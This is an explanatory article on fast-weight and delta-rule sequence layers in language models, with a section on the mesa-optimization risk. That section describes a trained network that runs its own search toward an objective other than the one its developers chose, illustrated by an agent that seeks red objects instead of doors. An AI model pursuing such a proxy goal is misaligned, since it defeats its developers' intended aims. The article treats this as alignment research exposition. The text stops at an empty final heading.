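# Sequence layers that optimize as they run: fast weights, test-time training and the mesa-optimization question

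## Two kinds of learning in one network

A sequence layer with built-in optimization is a part of a neural network that runs a step of an optimization algorithm each time it processes a piece of input. Each step adjusts a small model inside the layer to fit the input so far. Engineers build such layers mainly because they process long texts with relatively little computation, and several families of released language models now use them. The layers are also relevant to an older concern in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Researchers in the field worry that training might produce a network that runs its own optimization toward a goal nobody chose.

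### Sequence models and gradient descent

A sequence model turns one sequence into another. The most familiar kind is the language model, which assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens. Tokens are the units of text the model takes as input, and they are usually somewhat smaller than words, as Mueller (2026) explains in *Words, Morphemes, and Characters*. Given the words "so long and thanks for", a language model returns a probability for every token that could come next.

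The network computes those probabilities using many numbers called weights, which training sets by gradient descent. A loss function measures how wrong the network's output is, and the gradient of the loss shows which way changing each weight would increase it. The algorithm moves every weight slightly in the opposite direction, then repeats the process on new data.

A model with one weight, w, can show how gradient descent works. The model predicts w × x, and w starts at 1. For the input 2 the correct output is 6, but the model outputs 2, so the squared error is 16. The slope of that error with respect to w is −16, so with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent raises w by 1.6 to 2.6. The model now outputs 5.2, and the squared error drops to 0.64. A language model is trained the same way with billions of weights, and its loss is low when it gives a high probability to the token that came next.

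### Attention and its growing memory

To predict well, the model has to use words that may be far back in the text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". The sentence could continue with "was too tired", where "it" is the chicken, or "was too wide", where "it" is the road. A useful internal representation of "it" should therefore draw on both nouns and little on "because".

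Softmax attention, the central mechanism of the transformer networks behind most language models, does this with three vectors per token. The layer multiplies each token's representation by three trained matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query stands for the token as the one now looking back, the key for the token as something a later query can match, and the value for the content it passes on when matched. For the token at position t, the layer scores every position j up to and including t by the dot product of query and key, scaled by the vectors' length d:

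sₜⱼ = qₜ · kⱼ / √d

The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that are positive and add up to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

αₜⱼ = exp(sₜⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sₜᵢ)

yₜ = Σⱼ αₜⱼ vⱼ

For example, if we ignore the other words and the query for "it" scores 2 against "chicken", 2 against "road" and 0 against "because", the softmax gives each noun a weight of about 0.47 and "because" about 0.06.

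This works very well but takes a lot of memory. Any later token may need any earlier key or value, so the layer keeps them all in a key-value cache. In *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, Singh (2026) calculates that each token adds 327,680 bytes to the cache of Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta. A text of 128,000 tokens takes up 42 gigabytes, and a million tokens take up 328 gigabytes, which is more than four H100 accelerators can hold, even before counting the model's weights. Each new token also takes longer to process as the cache grows, because the layer has to read the whole cache again.

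A recurrent layer avoids this by carrying a state of fixed size from one token to the next. Each new token changes the numbers in the state without adding more, so the work per token stays constant. But while attention keeps a separate entry for each token, a recurrent layer has to compress the whole text into its state, which loses some of the information.

A growing number of flagship open models interleave a few full-attention layers with many layers of fixed or bounded state, according to *Prefill-as-a-Service*, a 2026 paper on serving such models. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, has 8 full-attention layers and 24 recurrent ones. Its attention cache grows by 16,384 numbers per token, while its recurrent state stays at about 12.6 million numbers (Shin, 2026, *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs*). The two are equal in size at about 768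 tokens, roughly a page or two of text. At 32,000 tokens, the cache is about forty times as large as the recurrent state.

### Slow weights, fast weights and a template

A recurrent layer's performance depends on how it updates its state. In a simple design, the state is a list of numbers, and a fixed formula mixes each new token into it. In the layers covered here, the state is the weights of a small model, and each update trains that model.

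This gives the network two sets of weights. The slow weights are the ordinary ones, which are set during training and then normally stay fixed. The fast weights change at every token. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) describes the arrangement as two networks, a slow one that generates changes to the weights of a fast one. A network's weights can be seen as its program, so the slow network programs the fast one. In most practical designs, each network has only one layer, and the fast weights form a single matrix.

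A general template covers most of these designs. It has a state W, which holds the fast weights, and an inner objective ℓ, which measures how badly the fast weights fit the current token. From each token the slow weights produce a key, a value and a query, as in attention. The layer then takes a step of gradient descent on the inner objective and reads out its answer with the query:

update: Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − ηₜ ∇ℓ(Wₜ₋₁; kₜ, vₜ)

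read-out: yₜ = f(qₜ; Wₜ)

Here f is the small model whose weights are W, and ηₜ is the step size. *It's All Connected* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) uses this form of the update and sorts some twenty architectures by the choices each makes within such a scheme. A common inner objective is the squared error ‖f(kₜ; W) − vₜ‖², which is small when the fast weights return the right value for the key. With a memory of a single number, W = 1, a key of 2, a value of 6 and a step size of 0.1, the update is the same calculation as the one above, except that it now happens while the network is reading and nobody has to be training it. A query of 2 returns 2 before the step and 5.2 after it.

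This is useful for recall. In *Test-time regression*, Wang, Shi and Fox (2025) borrow an example from earlier work, in which a model must predict the word that follows "Hakuna Matata, it means no worries for the rest of your days. Hakuna". Even if the phrase is new to the model, it can complete it if it stored "Matata" under "Hakuna" the first time. Wang and colleagues split recall into memorization, which they treat as fitting a regression to the key-value pairs so far, and retrieval, which is applying the fitted function to a query.

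The template is partly a matter of interpretation. Some designers started with an inner objective and derived the update from it, while others wrote an update that seemed sensible, and people later found an objective that it lowers. Irie and Gershman list about ten published update rules, each with a matching local loss. The list doesn't depend on which came first, and readers can't tell the order from the equations.

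### Training through the inner loop

The network as a whole still needs ordinary training, so one learning process is nested inside another. In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) call the updating of the fast weights the inner loop and the training of everything else the outer loop. In their design, the fast weights start each new text from the same values, W₀, so what the inner loop learned from one text does not carry over to the next. The outer loop learns across the whole training set, and what it learns is kept from one text to the next.

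The inner loop changes only W to reduce the inner objective, while the outer loop changes the matrices that produce keys, values and queries to reduce the next-token prediction loss. Those matrices stay fixed during the inner loop and determine which key-value pairs the fast weights have to fit. Sun and colleagues also let the outer loop learn the starting weights W₀ and the step size.

The important point is that the outer loop trains *through* the inner loop. A short case makes this concrete. Let f be a plain matrix, let W₀ be zero, and use the squared error. Suppose that earlier layers have arranged matters so that the first key stands for "Hakuna" and the first value for "Matata". One update gives

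W₁ = 2η v₁k₁ᵀ

To keep things simple, ignore everything the layer writes after that. When "Hakuna" comes round again with the query q, the layer returns

y = 2η (k₁ · q) v₁

If the network then gives "Matata" too low a probability, the outer loop computes how much the query, key, value and step size each contributed to the error. The key, value and step size affected y only through an update made many tokens earlier. Gradient descent in the outer loop adjusts the slow weights so that the inner loop would store something more useful next time. Because the inner loop's update contains a gradient, the outer loop has to take gradients of gradients, a technique already explored in meta-learning (training systems to learn).

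So the outer loop does not reward low inner loss in itself. In principle, the slow weights could define an inner problem whose solution makes little sense as a memory, as long as solving it helps predict the next token. The designer fixes the form of the inner objective, such as a squared error between an output and a target, while training determines what the outputs and targets represent.

Irie and Gershman, who write partly for neuroscientists, suggest that learning fast weights corresponds to learning in the brain, and learning slow weights to the evolution that gave the brain its ability to learn. The main paper on unintended optimization uses the same comparison as a warning.

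### Optimizers that training finds

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) starts by defining an optimizer as a system that internally searches through some space (of outputs, plans, policies or the like) for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent qualifies because it searches the space of possible weights. A planning program that compares possible plans also qualifies.

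The definition concerns what happens inside a system, so good results alone don't meet it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but runs no search itself, because its human designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues similarly say that training optimizes image classifiers to make few errors, but that the classifiers generally don't optimize anything themselves.

But training might sometimes produce a network that is itself an optimizer. Gradient descent could arrive at weights that make the network compare plans, because comparing plans helps with the task. In that case, Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer and the trained network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word meant as the opposite of "meta". The term describes the kind of algorithm the network as a whole carries out, not a separate agent inside it.

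Each of the two has its objective. The base objective is the criterion by which training selects among possible networks, for instance next-token loss or the reward in a game. The mesa-objective is the criterion the mesa-optimizer uses to select among its own possible outputs. Programmers write down the first. They do not directly specify the second, which is whatever training happened to find that produced good performance. Hubinger and colleagues put the relation in two lines:

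θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Training selects the weights θ whose behavior π scores best on the base objective, and the network selects its behavior using the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective affects which weights training selects only through the behavior it produces. If two mesa-objectives produce the same behavior on the training data, the base objective gives no basis for selecting one over the other.

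The paper's toy example is a maze. An agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and in every training maze the doors are red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the trained agent may still go to the door, in which case Hubinger and colleagues would call it robustly aligned. It may instead steer skillfully to the red objects, which would make it pseudo-aligned, because it matched the base objective only on the training data. It may also do neither competently, which is an ordinary failure to generalize. The red-seeking agent is the worrying one because it remains competent in the new maze but pursues the wrong objective. The paper's large-scale example is human evolution, which selected for reproductive success but produced people who act on goals of their own, and some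 of them decide to have no children.

Hubinger and colleagues see two safety problems in this. First, a system might run a powerful optimization that its programmers never intended, and take extreme actions as a result. Second, even where an optimizer is wanted, it might pursue something other than the base objective. They call solving the second problem inner alignment, as distinct from outer alignment, which is getting the base objective itself to match what people want. They acknowledged that this was speculative. In 2019 they held that existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and they noted that nobody had a general, precise definition of "optimizer" to check a given network against.

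The layers in the template above do not fit neatly into this picture. Irie and Gershman remark in passing that people often call optimization inside a trained model "mesa-optimization", and they apply the idea to fast weights. But Hubinger and colleagues used the term for optimizers that training discovers. They treated hard-coded optimization, in which programmers supply the algorithm, as a possible way to reduce the need for mesa-optimizers. In a fast-weight layer, programmers write the update rule and the form of the inner objective, while training determines the objective's content. It is therefore unclear whether building in the optimizer reduces the worry about mesa-optimizers, increases it, or replaces it with a worry about what training does with an optimizer that is already there.

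## Linear attention as a memory written by addition

The simplest layer that fits the template adds a new matrix to its fast weights at every token and never removes anything. Researchers arrived at this design around 1990, when they wanted a short-term memory for small neural networks, and again in 2020, when they wanted transformers that needed less compute.

### From fast weights to a network that writes them

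Neural networks of the 1980s mostly kept short-term information in the activity of their units and long-term knowledge in their weights. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, instead gave every connection two weights, which were added together to set its strength. The slow weight changed gradually and held long-term knowledge. The fast weight changed more quickly and shrank toward zero, by 1% after each update in their simulation, so it reflected only the recent past.

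Hinton and Plaut used fast weights to repair forgetting. They trained a network on 100 random pairs of ten-bit patterns until it had learned them perfectly, then trained it on 5 new pairs, which damaged its memory of the old ones. When they retrained it on some of the old pairs, even just 10 of the 100, the rest at first improved almost as much, because the fast weights temporarily cancelled the damage. No part of the network controlled what was written into the fast weights. The fast and slow weights followed the same error gradient and differed only in learning rate and decay.

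Schmidhuber (1991), in *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, added a second, slow network to do the writing. Both networks read the same input, and the fast one produces the output. Gradient descent trains the slow network through the changes it makes to the fast network's weights, as the outer loop does in the template. In one experiment, the input described a car owner who parks in one of three slots, goes away and later has to remember where the car is. Within 6,000 time steps, the slow network learned to strengthen the fast connection between an input unit meaning "where is my car?" and the output unit for the right slot. A single weight could therefore hold a temporary fact that other networks of the time needed a whole unit to store.

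The obvious design gives the slow network one output for every fast weight, so a fast network with 128 inputs and 128 outputs would need 16,384. Schmidhuber's alternative has one output for each input and output unit of the fast network, 256 in all, and changes each fast weight by the product of the slow network's outputs for the two units it connects. Schmidhuber called this "Hebb-like", after the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that a connection grows stronger when the units at both ends are active together. The 1991 paper tested this version only on a small task, remembering whether one event had occurred since another. The system learned it within 800 time steps, compared with 300 for the design with one output per weight. The journal version, Schmidhuber's *Learning to Control Fast-Weight Memories* (1992), presented the whole approach as an alternative to recurrent networks.

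In today's terms, the numbers for the fast network's input units form a key k, and those for its output units form a value v. The table of all their products is the outer product v kᵀ. In 1972, Teuvo Kohonen had already described storing pairs as a sum of outer products, under the name correlation matrix memory. Schmidhuber added a way to learn what to store.

### Dropping the softmax

Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, came to the same update while trying to make attention cheaper. The derivation takes only a few lines. We start with softmax attention, leave out the softmax and the scaling, and use the raw scores to weight the values:

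yₜ = Σⱼ vⱼ (kⱼᵀ qₜ)

Each score kⱼᵀqₜ is a single number, so we can move the brackets:

vⱼ (kⱼᵀ qₜ) = (vⱼ kⱼᵀ) qₜ

The left side compares the key with the query first, so the layer has to keep every key until the query arrives. The right side combines the key with its value first, which it can do without knowing the query. Since the query is the same in every term, we can move it outside the sum and call the sum Wₜ:

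yₜ = (Σⱼ vⱼ kⱼᵀ) qₜ = Wₜ qₜ

The sum up to token t is the sum up to token t − 1 plus one more term, so

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ, starting from W₀ = 0

This is the simplest form of linear attention. The layer can discard each key and value as soon as it has added their product to W, which makes it a recurrent layer with W as its state. The regrouping fails with a softmax because the exponential applies to the dot product of the key and query. Katharopoulos and colleagues reported that their linear transformer generated very long sequences up to 4,000 times faster than an ordinary transformer.

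Their own version is a little more elaborate. It passes keys and queries through a function φ that makes every entry positive, and it divides the result by the total of the scores, which a second running sum z makes easy to compute:

yₜ = Wₜ φ(qₜ) / (zₜᵀ φ(qₜ)), where zₜ = zₜ₋₁ + φ(kₜ)

The values then get positive weights that add up to one, as with softmax. Later designs often leave out the division, which Irie and Gershman describe as unnecessary in practice. A φ that reproduced softmax exactly would need infinitely many entries, so no finite matrix could hold the result.

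Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, pointed out that this is the same core computation as in the 1991 design. The trained matrices that produce keys and values are the slow network, W is the fast network, and the outer product is the weight change. The 1991 version differed slightly, in that its experiments squashed each fast weight into the range from 0 to 1 and its fast network read the current input directly, without a separately computed query.

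The equivalence holds for attention without the softmax, and most of attention's power as a memory depends on the softmax. Irie and Gershman note that a layer could keep every key and value in a growing cache and still, without the softmax, do no more than the fixed-size matrix does. The loss shows up in prediction. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021), in *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers*, trained both kinds of model on WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia text. Each model had 44 million weights and saw 256 tokens at a time. The ordinary transformer reached a perplexity of 34.1 and the linear one 38.3. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

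### What the matrix can hold

An example with two keys shows what goes wrong. Let keys have two entries and values be single numbers, so that W is just a pair of numbers. We want to store the value 1 under the key k₁ = (1, 0) and the value 2 under k₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both keys have length 1. The first write gives W = (1, 0). The second adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), so

W = (2.2, 1.6)

Reading with k₁ now returns 2.2, although we stored 1. Reading with k₂ returns 2.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 2.6, although we stored 2.

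Both errors come from the overlap between the keys, whose dot product is 0.6. The answer for k₁ contains its own value plus 0.6 times the other value, 1 + 1.2. The answer for k₂ is 2 + 0.6 for the same reason. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, write the general case as a signal and a noise term:

W kᵢ = vᵢ (kᵢᵀ kᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ (kⱼᵀ kᵢ)

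Recall is exact for all possible values only if every key has length 1 and is at right angles to every other key. A d-dimensional space has room for at most d such keys, so the memory can hold at most d associations without interference. In a synthetic recall test with 64-dimensional keys, Schlag and colleagues saw errors begin at about 60 associations.

With random keys, recall degrades sooner. Zhong and colleagues calculate that the noise-to-signal ratio grows as N/d for N stored pairs in d dimensions, so noise and signal are about equally strong at 128 pairs and 128 dimensions. For softmax attention under similar assumptions, the dimension needed for accurate recall grows only with the square of the logarithm of N.

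Two dimensions are enough for two associations, so the two-key example fails for a different reason. The memory W = (1, 1.75) returns exactly 1 for k₁ and 2 for k₂. Addition doesn't produce this memory, because the second write doesn't depend on what the memory already returns for k₂. The dimension becomes a hard limit only with a third key, such as (0, 1). That key equals (k₂ − 0.6 k₁)/0.8, so any linear memory that gets the first two right must return 1.75 for it, whatever value we wanted to store there. A better update rule can therefore remove the errors in the example, but it can't raise the limit of d associations for exact recall of arbitrary values.

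Designers can raise that limit by expanding each key into a longer vector before writing it, which also enlarges the matrix. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) uses an expansion that squares the overlap between keys. In the example, the overlap would fall from 0.6 to 0.36, and the memory would return 1.72 and 2.36 instead of 2.2 and 2.6. In an idealized analysis, the number of pairs the memory can hold then grows with the square of the original key dimension.

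A model often only has to pick the right item from a list, which is easier than exact recall because the right item just needs a higher score than the others. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* that with random keys and targets, the best possible d × d matrix can do this for n pairs as long as d² is more than about 2n log n. Plain addition works once d² exceeds 8n log n. These limits are exact only as d grows large, but at d = 128 they come to roughly 1,160 pairs for the best matrix and 350 for addition, both well above 128. So a linear-attention layer can remain useful even when its answers are no longer exact, especially if later layers clean them up.

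### A gradient step that ignores the error

To fit linear attention into the template, we need an inner objective that the update lowers. Irie and Gershman give this one:

ℓ(W) = −vₜᵀ W kₜ

Here W kₜ is what the memory returns for the current key, and the objective is minus its dot product with the wanted value. It falls as the output points more strongly in the value's direction. To find the gradient, take the entry of W in row a and column b. It appears in the objective only once, multiplied by −vₐk_b, so that is its slope. The whole gradient is −vₜkₜᵀ, and a step of size 1 gives

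Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − (−vₜ kₜᵀ) = Wₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ

So the additive update is one step of gradient descent. But the gradient does not depend on W, so the step is the same whether the memory already has the right answer, has the wrong one or is empty. The objective also has no minimum (unless the key or the value is zero). *Exact Flow Linear Attention* (2025) calls it an "unbounded correlation objective" and adds that the memory may grow without bound, since nothing in the objective erases old associations.

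In the example, the memory returned 0.6 for k₂ before the second write, and the inner objective for that pair was −1.2. After the write, the memory returned 2.6 and the objective was −5.2. Writing the same pair again would raise the answer to 4.6 and lower the objective to −9.2. Each repetition would improve the inner objective while moving the answer further from 2.

An objective of this kind is also too easy to find. If a layer adds a matrix U to its state W, and U doesn't depend on W, then the update is a gradient descent step on minus the sum of the entrywise products of U and W. This is true even if U is random. Describing linear attention as gradient descent is therefore very weak evidence that it optimizes anything. The objective also played no part in the invention of linear attention. Schmidhuber multiplied pairs of numbers so that his network would need fewer outputs, and Katharopoulos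 and colleagues changed the order of the multiplications in attention.

The description is more useful for finding better designs, which can come from changing the objective. Adding a penalty on the size of W gives the objective a minimum and makes old content fade. Replacing the dot product with a squared error gives the delta rule, which does take W's current output into account.

The additive update does carry out real learning in one case, when the slow weights supply errors as values. Adding outer products then amounts to gradient descent on a meaningful loss. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) points out that gradient descent on an ordinary linear layer also adds an outer product at each step. The key is the layer's input, and the value is the negative gradient of the loss at the layer's output, which works as an error signal. Irie and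 Gershman go through a construction of this kind by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues. Each token contains an example z and its correct answer f(z). The slow weights turn z into the key and W₀z − f(z), the error of a fixed starting model W₀, into the value. Apart from a minus sign that a later layer can flip, the sum of the outer products is exactly the change that one gradient step on the total squared error would make to W₀.

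This layer completes only one step, however many examples it reads, because it computes every error using W₀ rather than the current memory. The update rule is the same as before, and only the slow weights differ. If a trained linear-attention network worked this way, the regression would have come from training, using an update rule that the network's designers may have chosen only for speed.

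## The delta rule, from DeltaNet to Kimi K3

Linear attention makes its errors because it writes the same thing whatever the memory already holds. An inner objective that measures the squared error fixes this:

ℓ(W) = ½ ‖vₜ − W kₜ‖²

The error inside the bars is the target value minus what the memory returns for the key. The objective is zero when the two are equal and rises again if the returned value overshoots the target. The ½ only simplifies the next formula.

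To find the gradient, take the entry of W in row a and column b. Raising it slightly raises entry a of the output by k_b times as much, so the slope of the objective is −eₐk_b, where e is the error. The whole gradient is −e kₜᵀ, and a step of size βₜ gives

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + βₜ (vₜ − Wₜ₋₁ kₜ) kₜᵀ

This is the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. Schlag and colleagues built it into a linear transformer in 2021, in a design now called DeltaNet. They described the rule in an algebraically equivalent way, as editing a memory. The layer looks up the value stored under the current key, mixes it with the new value, and replaces the old value with the mixture.

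The slow weights compute the step size βₜ for each token by squashing a weighted sum of the token's representation into the range from 0 to 1. The outer loop therefore trains the network to write some tokens strongly and others hardly at all. Above the first layer, a token's representation carries information about earlier tokens, so the step size can depend on context.

### The two keys again

In the two-key example, the first write again gives W = (1, 0). For k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) this memory returns 0.6, and the wanted value is 2, so the error is 1.4. With β = 1, the layer adds 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.84, 1.12), which gives

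W = (1.84, 1.12)

Reading with k₂ now returns 1.84 × 0.6 + 1.12 × 0.8 = 2 exactly, where addition gave 2.6. Writing the same pair again would change nothing, because the error is zero. Reading with k₁ returns 1.84, which is closer to the stored value of 1 than the 2.2 from addition, but still far off.

Many memories return 2 for k₂, and the step lands on the one closest to (1, 0). So the layer makes the smallest change that fits the new pair, but it doesn't check what the change does to older pairs, because the inner objective covers only the current token. Here the step lowered the objective for k₂ from 0.98 to 0 and raised it for k₁ from 0 to about 0.35. If the layer could reread the two pairs in turn, the error on k₁ would shrink to 36% of its previous size each round, and W would approach the perfect memory (1, 1.75). It reads each pair only once, however.

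The length of the key also matters. After a write, the remaining error for that key is 1 − β‖k‖² times the old one, so with a long enough key each write makes the error larger. Schlag and colleagues prevented this by dividing each key by the sum of its entries, which their design keeps positive, and their models diverged without it. Later designs scale every key to length 1. The memory's new answer is then a plain mixture:

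Wₜ kₜ = (1 − βₜ) Wₜ₋₁ kₜ + βₜ vₜ

With βₜ = 1 the new value replaces the old answer, and with βₜ = 0 the layer leaves its memory alone.

The label "gradient descent" means little for linear attention but is more informative for the delta rule. Suppose a layer read its memory with one key, k, but wrote the correction under a key h that points in another direction, adding (v − W k)hᵀ. This update is not a gradient step on any function of W, because in a true gradient the effect of one weight on another weight's slope equals the reverse effect, and here the two differ. The delta rule meets this condition because it reads and writes with the same key. Still, the problem it solves consists of only one example, and if the key has length 1, a single step with β = 1 solves it exactly.

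### What correction gained in 2021

Schlag and colleagues tested the rule on a task that requires overwriting. The model read 40 random pairs, drawn from 20 possible keys and 20 possible values, so keys often reappeared with new values. It then had to return the latest value for one of the keys. The additive rule failed, and the delta rule did best of the four versions they tried. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a guide to running a recent model, gives the example of a text which states that Zhang San lives in Beijing and later that he has moved to Shanghai. An additive memory is likely to return a blend of the two cities.

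On WikiText-103, the delta rule lowered the linear model's perplexity from 38.3 to 35.5, closing about two-thirds of the gap to the ordinary transformer's 34.1. In larger models, with 90 million weights, it closed a little under half of the gap. The transformer scored 29.6, and the linear model scored 33.0 with addition and 31.5 with the delta rule. The delta rule reduced speed by about 5%.

The difference was much greater when Schlag and colleagues carried the memory over from one stretch of text to the next instead of emptying it. The additive model broke down, with a perplexity above 260, while the delta model improved to 29.4. Transformer-XL, a transformer that keeps a limited cache of earlier tokens, scored 65.5 with a state of the same size. It needed eight times as much state to reach 30.1, and with 48 times as much it scored 25.5, clearly better than the delta model. These models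 are small by today's standards, but it is still true that the delta rule makes good use of a small state and that a large cache holds more.

### Taking many steps at once

An additive memory is a sum, so a computer can calculate many of its terms at once, in any order. Under the delta rule, each write depends on what the memory returned just before, and therefore on every earlier write. A direct implementation has to process the text one token at a time, which uses the hardware inefficiently. According to the figures in codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Nvidia's H100 accelerator multiplies matrices about fifteen times faster in its dedicated units than in its general-purpose cores, but a single token doesn't require enough computation to use those units fully.

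Songlin Yang and colleagues removed this obstacle in 2024, in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*. Their method cuts the text into chunks. Let S be the memory at the start of a chunk, and let uᵢ be what the layer actually writes under the chunk's i-th key, that is, βᵢ times the error. At any point in the chunk, the memory is S plus the writes so far. Putting this into the delta rule gives

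uᵢ = βᵢ (vᵢ − S kᵢ − Σⱼ<ᵢ (kⱼ · kᵢ) uⱼ)

The equations now use the overlaps between keys instead of the memories in the middle of the chunk. A computer can find all the overlaps with one matrix multiplication. It can then solve the small set of linear equations in order, because each write depends only on earlier ones. In the two-key example, S is zero, so u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4, as before. Finally, it adds all the writes to S at once.

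Apart from rounding, the result is the same as taking the gradient steps one at a time. Moonshot AI's code for Kimi K3 uses chunks of 16 tokens, so a million-token text takes 62,500 sequential steps rather than a million.

### Gates that forget

The delta rule removes old content only when a similar key comes along. Everything else stays in the matrix, where it interferes with later reads. Gated DeltaNet, by Yang, Jan Kautz and Ali Hatamizadeh, therefore shrinks the whole memory before each write. *SWGDN* (2026), a paper on improving the design, sets out the update in two parts, which in the symbols used here are

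W̄ₜ = gₜ Wₜ₋₁

Wₜ = W̄ₜ + βₜ (vₜ − W̄ₜ kₜ) kₜᵀ

The forget gate gₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that the slow weights compute for each token. If it stays at 0.99, an association loses half its strength in 69 tokens, and at 0.999 this takes about 690. A gate near 0 nearly empties the memory, which can help when a text changes topic.

*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) treats the gate as weight decay, which engineers use in ordinary training to keep weights small. Multiplying W by g is a gradient step of size 1 on the penalty ½(1 − g)‖W‖². So a gated layer takes two steps per token, first moving W toward zero and then toward fitting the current pair.

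One gate for the whole matrix is a blunt tool. Zhang and colleagues, who work at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave each entry of the key its own gate in a layer they called Kimi Delta Attention. Only the first line of the update changes:

W̄ₜ = Wₜ₋₁ Diag(gₜ)

Here gₜ is a list with one number per key entry, and Diag(gₜ) is a matrix with those numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying W by Diag(gₜ) scales each column of W separately. If we apply the gates (1, 0.5) to the memory (1.84, 1.12), we get (1.84, 0.56). The answer for k₁ stays at 1.84, because only the first entry of k₁ is nonzero, while the answer for k₂ falls from 2 to about 1.55. So a layer can keep some kinds of content for a whole document and drop others within a few tokens.

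The gates also carry information about word order, since an older write has passed through more of them. Moonshot relies on this in Kimi Linear and Kimi K3, whose attention layers have no position encoding.

A still newer variant, Gated DeltaNet-2, stretches the gradient description. Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Attention Architectures*, write it in the same notation as its predecessors. It replaces the single step size with a list bₜ, which controls how much the layer erases through each key entry, and a list wₜ, which controls how much it writes to each value entry:

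Wₜ = W̄ₜ + (wₜ ⊙ vₜ − W̄ₜ (bₜ ⊙ kₜ)) kₜᵀ

The symbol ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two lists. This layer reads with bₜ ⊙ kₜ but writes under kₜ. These two keys generally point in different directions, so the second step is no longer a plain gradient step on any objective. It can still be described as a gradient step if each column of W has its own step size, 1 divided by the matching entry of bₜ. The update then lowers the squared distance between wₜ ⊙ vₜ and what the memory returns for bₜ ⊙ kₜ. This is still error correction, but the reader has to work out the inner objective from the update.

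Cerruti and colleagues at ETH Zurich also compared the variants by training 350-million-weight models on 15 billion tokens each. Kimi Delta Attention reached the lowest loss, and Gated DeltaNet trained fastest. In a separate experiment, they added each layer's error on its inner problem to the value the next layer had to store, but this brought no improvement. Passing up the value itself, by a different route, helped a little. In these models, the inner error was useful for correcting a layer's own memory, but the researchers found no wider use for it.

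### Kimi Linear against full attention

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the newer rules had closed the gap in quality between linear and softmax attention. Their Kimi Linear model has 48 billion weights and uses 3 billion of them for each token. Three of every four sequence layers use Kimi Delta Attention, and the fourth uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), a form of full softmax attention that compresses the cache. They compared this hybrid with a version that uses MLA in every layer and a hybrid that uses Gated DeltaNet. All three models were the same size, and each was trained with the same recipe on 1.4 trillion tokens.

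The scores below are percentages, except for the average in the last row. The first three rows show scores for the models before instruction training, and the others show scores from tests on texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.7 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
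| EvalPlus (programming) | 59.5 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| RULER (finding facts in long texts) | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| Frames (questions across documents) | 60.5 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Average of all long-text tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

The paper's abstract claims a win "across all evaluated tasks", which slightly overstates the results. Before instruction training, Kimi Linear beat full attention on 13 of 14 tests and tied on the other. After instruction training, it won 10 of 12. On long texts, it won five of eight. That is still a strong result for a model in which most layers have a fixed-size memory, although the comparison comes from the company that developed it.

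It is harder to tell how much the delta rule contributed. On long texts, the Gated DeltaNet hybrid did worse than full attention. So did a version of Kimi Linear that kept an ordinary position encoding in its attention layers, which averaged 51.8. Kimi Linear's advantage on long texts thus depended on the finer gates and on using them, instead of a position encoding in the attention layers, to encode position.

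Cleaner evidence that the correction itself helps comes from small two-layer models that Zhang and colleagues trained on three artificial tasks: repeating a sequence backwards, recalling the values of several keys, and keeping track of 64 stacks of items. Mamba2, a recurrent layer that has a forget gate but adds its writes without correcting them, failed all three. Both delta designs could learn them, and Kimi Delta Attention did best.

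The full-attention layers remain necessary too. In a series of smaller models, the three-to-one mixture had the lowest perplexity on held-out text, 5.65, compared with 5.77 for full attention alone. Perplexity was 5.70 with seven delta layers per attention layer and 5.82 with fifteen, which is worse than full attention alone. Zhang and colleagues say the main bottleneck of purely linear models is retrieval from long texts, as we would expect when a 128 × 128 matrix has to store many thousands of associations.

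The savings come mostly from having only one layer in four with a growing cache, which shrinks the cache by up to 75%. At lengths of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, the hybrid processes a prompt about as fast as the full-attention model. At a million tokens, it processes the prompt 2.9 times as fast and generates new tokens up to about six times as fast, partly because the smaller cache leaves room to serve more requests at once.

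### From Qwen3.5 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

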